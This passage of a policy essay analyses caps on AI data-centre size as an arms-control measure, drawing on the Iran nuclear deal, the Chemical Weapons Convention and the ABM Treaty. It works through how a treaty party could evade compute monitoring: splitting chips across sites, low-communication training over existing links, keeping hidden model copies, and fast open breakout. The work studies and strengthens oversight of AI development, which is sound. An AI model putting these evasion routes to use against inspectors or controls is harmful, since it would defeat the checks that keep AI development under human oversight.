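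The case for an exemption is much stronger for existing campuses. Letting them continue as inference sites would preserve most of the $220 billion of capacity above a 100 MW ceiling. Their number is known, so inspectors could concentrate on them. With a ceiling near 1 MW, new inference sites might also need an exemption, because some models would barely fit.

### The industry's objections

Companies would complain first about shortages. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending wasn't buying enough computing to meet demand, and Tech Brew says OpenAI dropped its Sora video model partly to free up chips. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

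Supporters of a ceiling can answer that it limits the computing at each site, not the total across sites. A 5% rise in yearly costs is also small next to recent progress. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing did about 77% more agent work than a year earlier, and gains at that rate would offset the 5% rise in about a month.

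That answer is wrong if a cap delays construction. With capacity growing 2.6-fold a year, a six-month delay to all new sites would leave the world with 38% less computing capacity at any given date than it would otherwise have. The actual shortfall would be smaller because only part of new capacity is at sites above 100 MW, but users would notice it far more than the extra building costs.

Companies also object to slowing down while rivals carry on. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company won't limit the pace of its development alone, and that it would lose to competitors if it didn't use AI to speed up its own research. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a similar argument about countries, warning that authoritarian governments could take the lead. They want democracies to stay ahead but don't call for faster construction overall. A treaty that binds every major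 developer would remove much of this objection, but a national cap or a treaty that one side could secretly break would not.

Local governments may side with the industry because data centres bring them tax revenue. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres supply about 38% of the general fund, according to the industry. If ten smaller sites replaced a single huge campus, they would still pay tax, but probably to ten different counties, so a county that had counted on the campus would lose most of that income.

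## What do limits on nuclear, chemical and radar facilities show?

Past agreements have capped the size of uranium enrichment plants in Iran, plants that make chemical warfare agents, and missile defence radars. All of them also limited a country's total, either by allowing only one or two main sites or by capping the amount of material. A simple AI facility cap would limit the size of each site but not the country's total.

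### Iran's centrifuges

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5% and weapons need around 90%. Enrichment plants raise the share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, which push the slightly heavier uranium-238 towards the wall. One centrifuge raises the share very little, so engineers connect many in a cascade, where each stage feeds the next.

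Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU):

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. Enriching natural uranium to make 28 kg at 90% uranium-235, roughly enough for one bomb, takes about 5,400 SWU if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235.

Iran's 2015 agreement with the United States, five other powers and the European Union limited both its centrifuges and its uranium. *Annex I*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), contains the technical terms. Iran could run at most 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, in at most 30 cascades at Natanz for ten years. For 15 years it could enrich uranium only at Natanz, and to no more than 3.67%. It could keep 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow, an underground plant, but no uranium there.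 Its stock could not exceed 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%.

Negotiators wanted Iran to need about a year to make enough uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the limits, a period known as the breakout time. The table shows the calculation, assuming that an IR-1 does 0.9 SWU a year, which is close to the usual estimates.

| Machines enriching | Starting stock at 3.67% | Work needed (SWU) | Time |
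|---|---|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1s | none | 5,400 | 14 months |
| 5,060 IR-1s (the agreement) | 300 kg | 4,460 | 12 months |
| 6,104 IR-1s, including Fordow's | 300 kg | 4,460 | 10 months |
| 5,060 IR-1s | 1,250 kg | 1,470 | 4 months |
| 5,060 machines five times as fast | 300 kg | 4,460 | 10 weeks |

These times leave out losses and the weeks Iran would need to reconnect its cascades, but they show why the agreement needed several limits. A larger stock of uranium enriched to 3.67% would have cut the time to four months with no extra centrifuges, because most of the enrichment work is already done at that level.

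### Why the type of machine mattered

The last row of the table shows what would have happened if the agreement had counted centrifuges without naming the type. It assumes a fivefold gain per machine, which is cautious for the IR-6, one of Iran's newer designs. Replacing the machines one for one would have kept the count at 5,060 but cut the breakout time to ten weeks.

The agreement therefore restricted development as well. Iran could test only named centrifuge types in small numbers, such as one IR-5 or a cascade of up to ten IR-4s. It had to recombine the enriched and depleted streams from its IR-6 and IR-8 tests, so that testing produced no usable uranium. It could model new designs on computers, but for ten years it needed approval from the Joint Commission, the agreement's governing body, before building a prototype for mechanical testing.

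The restrictions were due to loosen over time. From the end of year eight, Iran could build up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, at first without rotors. By the end of year ten, it could have built 800 nearly complete machines, equal to about 4,000 IR-1s, counting each as five. The Bipartisan Policy Center, an American research organisation, called this a "surge capacity" that would be ready as soon as the first period ended.

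### Inspection, withdrawal and war

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could visit Natanz every day, and its instruments measured enrichment continuously. Its inspectors were to track uranium from the ore onwards for 25 years and keep an inventory of centrifuge rotor tubes for 20 years. Iran would have had to hide ore, rotors and a building to run a secret plant.

If inspectors suspected an undeclared site, Iran had 14 days to satisfy them. The Joint Commission then had seven days to decide what to do, and Iran had three more to comply, for a total of 24 days. Five of the commission's eight members were enough to decide, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access together. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues is weaker on this point because it requires a consensus that includes the United States and China.

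Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of its total, and 98% of its uranium stockpile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States nevertheless withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits a year later.

By June 2025 Iran had 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026). Under the formula above, uranium at 60% has already had about 99% of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. The stock would be enough for about nine bombs. A single cascade of 164 newer centrifuges could finish enriching enough for one bomb in a month, so a limit of 5,060 centrifuges would by then have given almost no protection.

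Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Nobody outside Iran has accounted for the enriched uranium since. Iran had declared a fourth plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began. The IAEA has never inspected it and does not know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

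A second war began on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed in April. In June the US and Iran signed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium (AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026)). Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports that the 60 days set aside for a final agreement ended on 17 August without one. In the quarter before the IAEA's November meeting, inspectors saw only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. On 5 December Iran's foreign minister said that talks could resume if Washington was serious.

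The original limits ended because a party left the agreement, not because Iran found a way around them. The later problems came mainly from material that Iran made after that.

### One small plant for chemical agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets countries make small amounts of the most dangerous agents for research, medicine and protection, such as testing gas masks. The treaty's Schedule 1 lists these agents, which include sarin and mustard gas. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them at any time and acquire no more than one tonne a year.

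The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out where a country may make them:

| Facility | Limit | Declared and inspected |
|---|---|---|
| A single small-scale facility | Vessels of up to 100 litres, and 500 litres in total | Yes |
| One other facility for protective work | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
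| Laboratories for the same civilian purposes | Under 100 g a year each | No |

The small-scale facility may not use production lines set up for continuous operation. Without that rule, an owner could obey the volume limit and still process a large amount of material in the same vessels. The 500-litre total does not count vessels of five litres or less, so an owner could add any number of those. The volume limits make large-scale production slow and awkward, while the one-tonne limit restricts the total amount.

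The one-tonne limit also covers production split among small laboratories. A country may have any number of them, but their output counts towards the same tonne. A country using only laboratories that each make less than 100 g a year would need more than 10,000 of them to make a tonne in a year.

A government must send the treaty's inspectorate the location, equipment list and detailed diagrams of a new small-scale facility at least 180 days before it opens. It must also give at least 180 days' notice of changes. Inspectors measure the vessels on their first visit, then monitor the site with further visits and instruments.

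By contrast, the convention does not cap the size of industrial plants that make Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemicals. Schedule 3 covers chemicals with large commercial uses, such as phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics. A site must be declared if one of its plants produces more than 30 tonnes of such a chemical in a year, according to acts.co.za's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with fewer commercial uses and has lower declaration thresholds.

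A limit in kilograms still holds when production methods improve, but it does not cover new substances until member states add them to the list. They added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, the year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. Changes can also relax the rules. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* includes a 1999 amendment that lets laboratories send up to five milligrams of saxitoxin, a poison they use in medical tests, without the usual 30 days' notice.

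### Radar power times antenna area

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against nuclear missiles. Each side feared that such a defence would lead the other to build more missiles. According to FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each country could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a missile field, at least 1,300 km apart. Each area could have up to 100 interceptor missiles and 100 launchers. A later amendment cut the number of areas to one per country. The Soviet Union kept its system at Moscow, and the United States dismantled its only site, in North Dakota, in 1976, according to PNND's *ABM Treaty*.

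Radars had the most detailed limits. According to an American statement in FAS (1988), large radars take years to build and are essential to a nationwide defence. A country that had secretly built them could then add the missiles much more quickly.

The negotiators needed a way to separate large radars from small ones. They chose a product that they called "potential", which FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* defines:

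potential = mean emitted power (watts) × antenna area (square metres)

Apart from listed exceptions, neither side could deploy a phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically, with a potential above three million. Potential is the emitted power in watts multiplied by the antenna area in square metres, so a radar emitting 30 kilowatts through 100 square metres of antenna is exactly at the limit, and so is one emitting 10 kilowatts through 300 square metres. A limit on power alone would have let builders compensate with a bigger antenna. The American TPP formula for chips multiplies speed by bit length for a similar reason.

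The product is also a reasonable measure of what a radar can do. When a radar searches a given area of sky in a given time, its range rises with the fourth root of the product, so doubling the product extends the range by 19% and halving it reduces the range by 16%. A country could therefore lose fairly little by building two radars below the limit instead of one above it. The treaty dealt with this by separately limiting the number of missile defence radars and banning any base for a nationwide defence.

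The treaty's limit on radar potential did not account for better electronics. Potential leaves out the receiver and the computers that interpret the echoes, so engineers could improve a radar considerably without changing its potential. The two sides foresaw new kinds of defence, such as lasers, but agreed only to discuss limits on them. In the 1980s the Reagan administration argued that this left it free to develop and test such systems, which started a long dispute over what the treaty allowed.

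### Krasnoyarsk

The treaty let both countries build new early-warning radars only at the edges of their territory, facing outwards. A radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors to incoming warheads. In 1983 American satellites detected a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the border it faced.

The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a purpose the treaty exempted. An internal note from December 1986 conceded that the antenna faced the wrong way and broke the treaty, according to a document from George Washington University. The government kept to its explanation in public for almost three more years.

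Outsiders had little difficulty seeing the radar. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that a Swedish company was selling a satellite photograph of it by April 1987. Members of the US Congress visited that September. According to Asia Times, they concluded that it was probably an early-warning radar, not one meant to direct a battle, and that it violated the letter of the treaty but not its spirit. The remaining dispute was about the radar's purpose, which photographs and a visit could not completely settle.

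The two sides also disagreed about the remedy. Soviet negotiators wanted to destroy only the face of the transmitter antenna and keep the building, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, promised to dismantle the station. He told his American counterpart that the planners had chosen the site for convenience and to save money (Arms Control Wonk (2019)). He then demanded an explanation of American radars in Greenland and England, which he said also broke the treaty (Los Angeles Times (1989)). Demolition began in May 1990, according to the Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990), about seven years after the discovery.

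The treaty lasted until 2002. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001. He wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited.

### How well AI sites fit the comparison

The next table sets the three agreements beside a hypothetical rule that caps each AI site at 100 MW and does nothing else.

| | Iran agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention | ABM Treaty | AI site cap |
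|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Centrifuges by type, kilograms of uranium | Kilograms of agent, litres of vessel | Sites, missiles, launchers, radar potential | Megawatts |
| Splitting among sites | Enrichment at Natanz only | One tonne for the whole country | Two sites, later one | Unlimited |
| Checks | Daily access, seals, ore and rotor records | Declarations, visits, instruments | Satellites | Satellites, with inspectors for close cases |
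| Better technology | Limits on testing and production | Additions to the list | Talks, then disputes | More computing per megawatt |

The second row shows the greatest difference. Enrichment is even easier to divide than training. Two plants with 2,530 centrifuges each do the same work as one with 5,060, and they need no fibre between them. If the agreement had limited Iran to 5,060 machines per plant and allowed any number of plants, a second plant would have cut the breakout time to six months. Protection against breakout came from the limits on total machines and material. Requiring all enrichment to take place at Natanz made violations easier to recognise, because a cascade of any size elsewhere was illegal.

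An AI treaty that copied this approach would limit the total number of chips and allow them only at listed sites. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts clusters above 16 H100-equivalents to listed sites. A cap on the size of each site has no real precedent as the main limit in an arms agreement.

**Civilian use** makes AI harder to control than enrichment. Iran was allowed to keep 6,104 centrifuges, all owned by one government. Colossus 2 alone has the computing speed of 1.475 million H100s, and thousands of companies, universities and public bodies own AI chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide. It caps only the agents with very little civilian use, and governments settled for declarations and inspections for chemicals that industry needs in bulk. By that standard, AI chips would be subject to a declaration threshold rather than a ceiling.

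A supporter of caps could answer that the danger comes from very large clusters, not individual chips, and that few civilian users need such clusters. But most of the computing at large sites goes into experiments, inference and other work, so the large clusters are largely civilian equipment too.

Production is one area where AI would be easier to monitor than nuclear technology. Iran made its own centrifuges, so inspectors had to monitor the machines that shaped the rotors. A few companies make almost all advanced AI chips and their memory, so inspectors would have fewer factories to watch.

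**Software** is a more serious difference. An IR-1 centrifuge does about the same amount of separative work every year, and getting much more requires a new machine. Better algorithms let the same AI chips produce a more capable model. If existing centrifuges had become six times as productive in a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for algorithms, the 12-month breakout time would have fallen to two months with no new hardware for inspectors to find.

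The Iran agreement offers a partial precedent for limiting research. Besides its rules on centrifuge testing, it banned Iran from using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices. But that ban covered one government and a small number of specialists, while researchers at many companies and universities work on AI training methods. Much of that work needs only an ordinary office and some computing time.

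**Copied models** have no equivalent in the other agreements. The missing Iranian uranium is alarming because it is a physical stock that must be somewhere, and inspectors could weigh it if they found it. If Iran diluted it, Iran would have to enrich it again. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes and fits on a single drive. An owner can delete one copy in front of an inspector and keep another, and no measurement of the site would reveal the second copy. So the 300 kg limit on enriched uranium, which lengthened Iran's breakout time as much as the limit on centrifuges did, can't carry over to AI.

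Inspectors would also need to act faster at computing sites, which have no material like uranium to detect. Uranium leaves particles that laboratories can detect long after the equipment has gone, which made a wait of up to 24 days more acceptable. An owner could empty a small computing site in a few days and leave only an ordinary room with a large power supply.

The Krasnoyarsk dispute shows the risk of rules that depend on a facility's purpose. An exemption for AI sites that only run inference would invite the same argument, with an operator saying that a large campus serves customers and a rival suspecting that it trains models. The seven-year dispute over Krasnoyarsk did limited harm in the 1980s because the radar was unfinished. A large AI site can be running within two years, and could complete many training runs during a dispute that long.

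The ABM Treaty also contains a rule that drafts of an AI agreement could copy. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them, but neither had to change its existing construction practices. Under the same wording, Amazon could keep using its standard data center design, which has no obvious cooling fans.

Politically, an AI cap would resemble the ABM Treaty more than the Iran agreement. Iran accepted limits that the other parties did not apply to themselves, in return for relief from sanctions. The United States and China would have to limit their own most valuable facilities, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defenses in 1972. That treaty lasted 30 years, which suggests that rivals can keep such a bargain. But missile defense did not work well at the time and had no commercial value, so the two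 superpowers sacrificed much less than the United States and China would by giving up large AI sites now.

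## Are a few large sites safer than many small ones?

A few large sites are easier to inspect and switch off than many small ones, but a party that breaks an agreement could finish a forbidden training run on one of them in days. The same run would take months on isolated small sites. But ordinary connections between data centres may be enough to link small sites together, so a cap on site size gives little protection unless the agreement also restricts networking.

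### Two rules that pull apart

A ceiling on site size pushes chips into more places, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would concentrate them. Under its Article V, governments would gather every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and keep the number of locations low enough for inspectors to monitor them all. They would have to consolidate further if the treaty's technical body asked. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only this one includes consolidation.

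Sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are, under private ownership, if inspectors could secure and monitor them. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

A treaty could contain both rules if the ceiling were high enough. For example, it could require small clusters to move into sites of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents and forbid any site above 100,000. A ceiling of 10,000 would be much harder to combine with Article V, because it would forbid the sites that the draft leaves in place.

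### Why gather the chips?

A few large sites would need fewer inspectors than many small ones. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. The 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's worldwide count would fill 202 sites of 100,000, or 2,020 sites of 10,000. With two resident inspectors at each site, as at American nuclear plants, the lower ceiling would require about 4,000 inspectors instead of 400. The total cost would rise less than tenfold, since checking individual chips takes the same work wherever they are. Even under the higher ceiling, the 202 full sites would become more than 1,300 in two years if world capacity continued to grow 2.6-fold a year.

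Large sites are also easier to switch off, because an operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort when inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping other computers out of AI sites, so that a shutdown affects only AI and other machines don't confuse the power readings. Small clusters are more likely to share a building with other tenants, as SpaceXAI's does in Atlanta. Scher and Thiergart would also keep AI chips off military bases, where inspectors might see secrets.

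Other countries could also disable consolidated chips more easily. Scher and colleagues expect this to discourage violations, and their draft allows military strikes as a last resort. Wildeford and Delaney doubt a related idea, that rival states could deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, they argue that a project's owner could rebuild, move the training elsewhere or put the chips underground, and that attacking a nuclear power could start a war. A commenter replied that states might centralise their computing on purpose to remain vulnerable to each other. That is plausible for states that have already agreed to limits, but without such an agreement, a state that expects an attack has good reason to scatter its chips.

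Another reason to start with few sites, according to Barnett, is that it may be practically impossible to gather chips again once they have spread to many small owners. He suggests that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead. A treaty that began with consolidated chips could still allow them to spread later.

### Why spread them out?

The main advantage of small sites is that each one trains models slowly. They also limit how much hardware anyone can seize at once. If chips were split equally among a hundred sites, a government that took over one site would get only 1% of them.

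This doesn't apply to stolen models. Barnett notes that the parameters of the best downloadable models take up about one terabyte, and that developers make many copies during normal training. Any site that runs a model holds a complete copy, so a hundred sites give thieves a hundred places to try. If each site independently had a 1% chance of a successful theft in a year, the chance of at least one would be:

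1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

Small sites may also be harder to protect, since each needs its own guards and security staff.

A more political argument for spreading chips across sites is that it could reduce the **concentration of power**. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that splitting training into parts that consumer hardware can handle would let networks of smaller developers build capable models without large central facilities. But a cap on site size doesn't guarantee that power is spread, because one company, such as Amazon, could own all the smaller sites. Spreading power would take a limit on each company's total chips, or a way for others to use them.

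Gathering chips in a few places creates opportunities for abuse, and Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse central AI infrastructure and the monitoring that goes with it. They consider the present course more dangerous, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. They compare an agreement with no agreement, so their comparison doesn't show that an agreement with few sites is safer than one with many.

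### How fast could someone break out?

Suppose a party has chips with a combined peak speed of 10^21 FLOP/s, or about a million H100-equivalents. That is roughly what Stargate Abilene holds. The party stops complying and starts a training run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. If all the chips are at one site, the run takes:

10^26 / (10^21 × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days

If the chips are instead split among a hundred isolated sites of 10^19 FLOP/s each, each site is a hundredth as fast and needs 289 days. All hundred sites could finish at about the same time, but they would produce a hundred separate models rather than one model a hundred times larger.

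If the party can link the sites, the total time is:

T = L + q × 2.9 days

L is the time it takes to create the links, and q is the extra computing that training across sites requires. Dedicated fibre adds about 5%, as in the earlier example of ten sites. For low-communication training, extending Epoch AI's estimate of the quality loss to a hundred sites gives a q of about 2.5. The linking times in the table are assumptions.

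| Arrangement | Time to link | Time to train | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large site | none | 2.9 days | 2.9 days |
| 100 sites, fast links already in place | none | 3 days | 3 days |
| 100 sites, low-communication training over existing connections | 1 day | 7 days | 8 days |
| 100 sites, new equipment on existing fibre | 90 days | 3 days | 93 days |
| 100 sites, new cables | 1 year | 3 days | about 1 year |
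| 100 isolated sites | never linked | 289 days | 289 days |

Isolating the sites makes the run a hundred times longer. That gives other countries months to respond, close to the one-year breakout time that negotiators wanted for Iran. But if the sites have good ordinary connections, the delay shrinks to about five days, and a party with those connections would have no reason to wait for new cables.

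The eight-day figure depends on low-communication training working at a much larger scale than anyone has publicly tested. But each site would hold about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the party would avoid the worst problems of very small clusters. Rahman found that the hardware cost of large dispersed runs rises much less steeply when each cluster can be larger.

Small sites also help less when the forbidden run is small. A run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take 42 minutes at the single large site and 2.9 days at an isolated small one. Neither gives other governments much time to confirm what is happening and agree on a response.

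To stop the run, other countries would have to disable either one large site within 2.9 days or all hundred isolated sites within 289 days. Disabling 99 of the isolated sites would not delay the last one. If the sites were linked, disabling half of them would roughly double the remaining training time.

### Can a treaty keep small sites apart?

By the earlier estimate, low-communication training of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need only about 11 gigabits per second, even without dedicated fibre. In the example, linked sites finish about 40 times sooner than isolated ones. To remove that advantage, a bandwidth limit would have to be roughly a fortieth of 11 gigabits per second, or less than 0.3 gigabits per second for each site.

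That could be too little for normal business. A site of 10^19 FLOP/s could hold about 60 of the newer 72-chip racks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a busy rack uses 1.4 megabytes per second, so the site would need about 0.7 gigabits per second just to answer text requests. A developer who exchanged training updates less often could manage with even less bandwidth. These rough figures suggest that a limit on a whole site's connection can't reliably separate training from inference.

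Limits on small groups inside the site work better because total training traffic rises with the number of groups, while total inference traffic does not.

### Large sites made of isolated groups

One design keeps the large declared sites but puts slow links between small groups of chips. The draft treaty already lets its technical body restrict bandwidth and delay between chips. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, gave the example of groups of 64 chips, but left open how large the groups and how tight the limits should be, and whether the limits would still work as low-communication training improved.

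This design keeps most of the advantages of consolidation, and it could make a secret run of 10^26 FLOP take years. Its weakness is open breakout, in which a party expels the inspectors, restores the fast links and uses all one million chips together. If restoring the links took one day, the run would finish after about four days, compared with 289 days at isolated small sites.

Removing the fast switches and cables would give other countries more warning than turning the links down, especially if the equipment were stored abroad. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger measures for parties worried about withdrawal:

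- The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters.
- New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working.
- Countries could place important AI infrastructure in a third country, which could confiscate it if they left the agreement.

Each measure would require a government to let others switch off or seize computing that its economy depends on. The draft instead requires a withdrawing country to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its large clusters before it leaves. This helps only if the country cooperates, since the run in the example would finish in less than a hundredth of the notice period.

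Scher and colleagues recognise that leaving chips intact may make breakout too fast. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could force a country to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but it would end the permitted uses of AI that depend on those chips. They chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring and enforcement.

### Stricter checks on larger sites

A treaty could also set several size limits, with tougher checks above each one. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan already set a lower threshold for licensing or reporting and a higher one for prohibition. The draft treaty allows checks to vary by site, depending on how likely the site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is.

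Rules based on facility size might require registration above 16 H100-equivalents, regular inspections above 1,000, and resident inspectors and isolated groups of chips above 10,000. The strictest checks would then apply at the sites where a violation could happen fastest.

Every threshold gives owners a reason to build just below it. A company that wanted to avoid resident inspectors could build ten sites of 9,900 H100-equivalents each, which would scatter the chips that Article V is meant to gather. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares a similar tactic, splitting a training run among cloud companies, to the way money launderers divide payments to stay below reporting limits. The draft forbids breaking up existing clusters to avoid the rules, but proving why a company chose a particular size for a new site would be harder. Counting linked sites together would reduce the problem,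 though inspectors would then have to check networks as well as buildings.

### Starting with the largest sites

An appendix to the draft gives a timetable for the kind of phased start described earlier. The third column below shows how long a cluster of the smallest size in each group would take to reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP, using 8-bit numbers at half of peak speed.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Monitoring begins by | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
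|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000–10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100–1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16–100 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The smallest clusters in each group come under monitoring at about the time they could finish a forbidden run, or shortly before. Larger clusters in the same group could finish one well before monitoring starts. A cluster with just under 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP by day 10, almost nine times the limit. One with just under 100 H100-equivalents could complete about six times the limit in two years. These runs would still be much smaller than 10^26 FLOP, so the timetable protects better against frontier training than against violations of the draft's own limit.

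Monitoring the largest sites from the first day would also require a lot of preparation. Governments would need to know where the sites are and have inspectors ready to keep owners from removing chips. Scher and colleagues suggest installing cameras and bandwidth limiters before the agreement takes effect. Assuming that cluster sizes follow the pattern found in an earlier survey, they expect most of the world's AI chips to be monitored quickly, though most clusters would take longer.

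The 120-day deadline in the draft's main text is stricter because it applies to all these clusters at once. Under that deadline, a cluster of just under 100 could barely reach 10^24 FLOP before monitoring began. But governments would have to find the smallest and least visible clusters in four months instead of two years.
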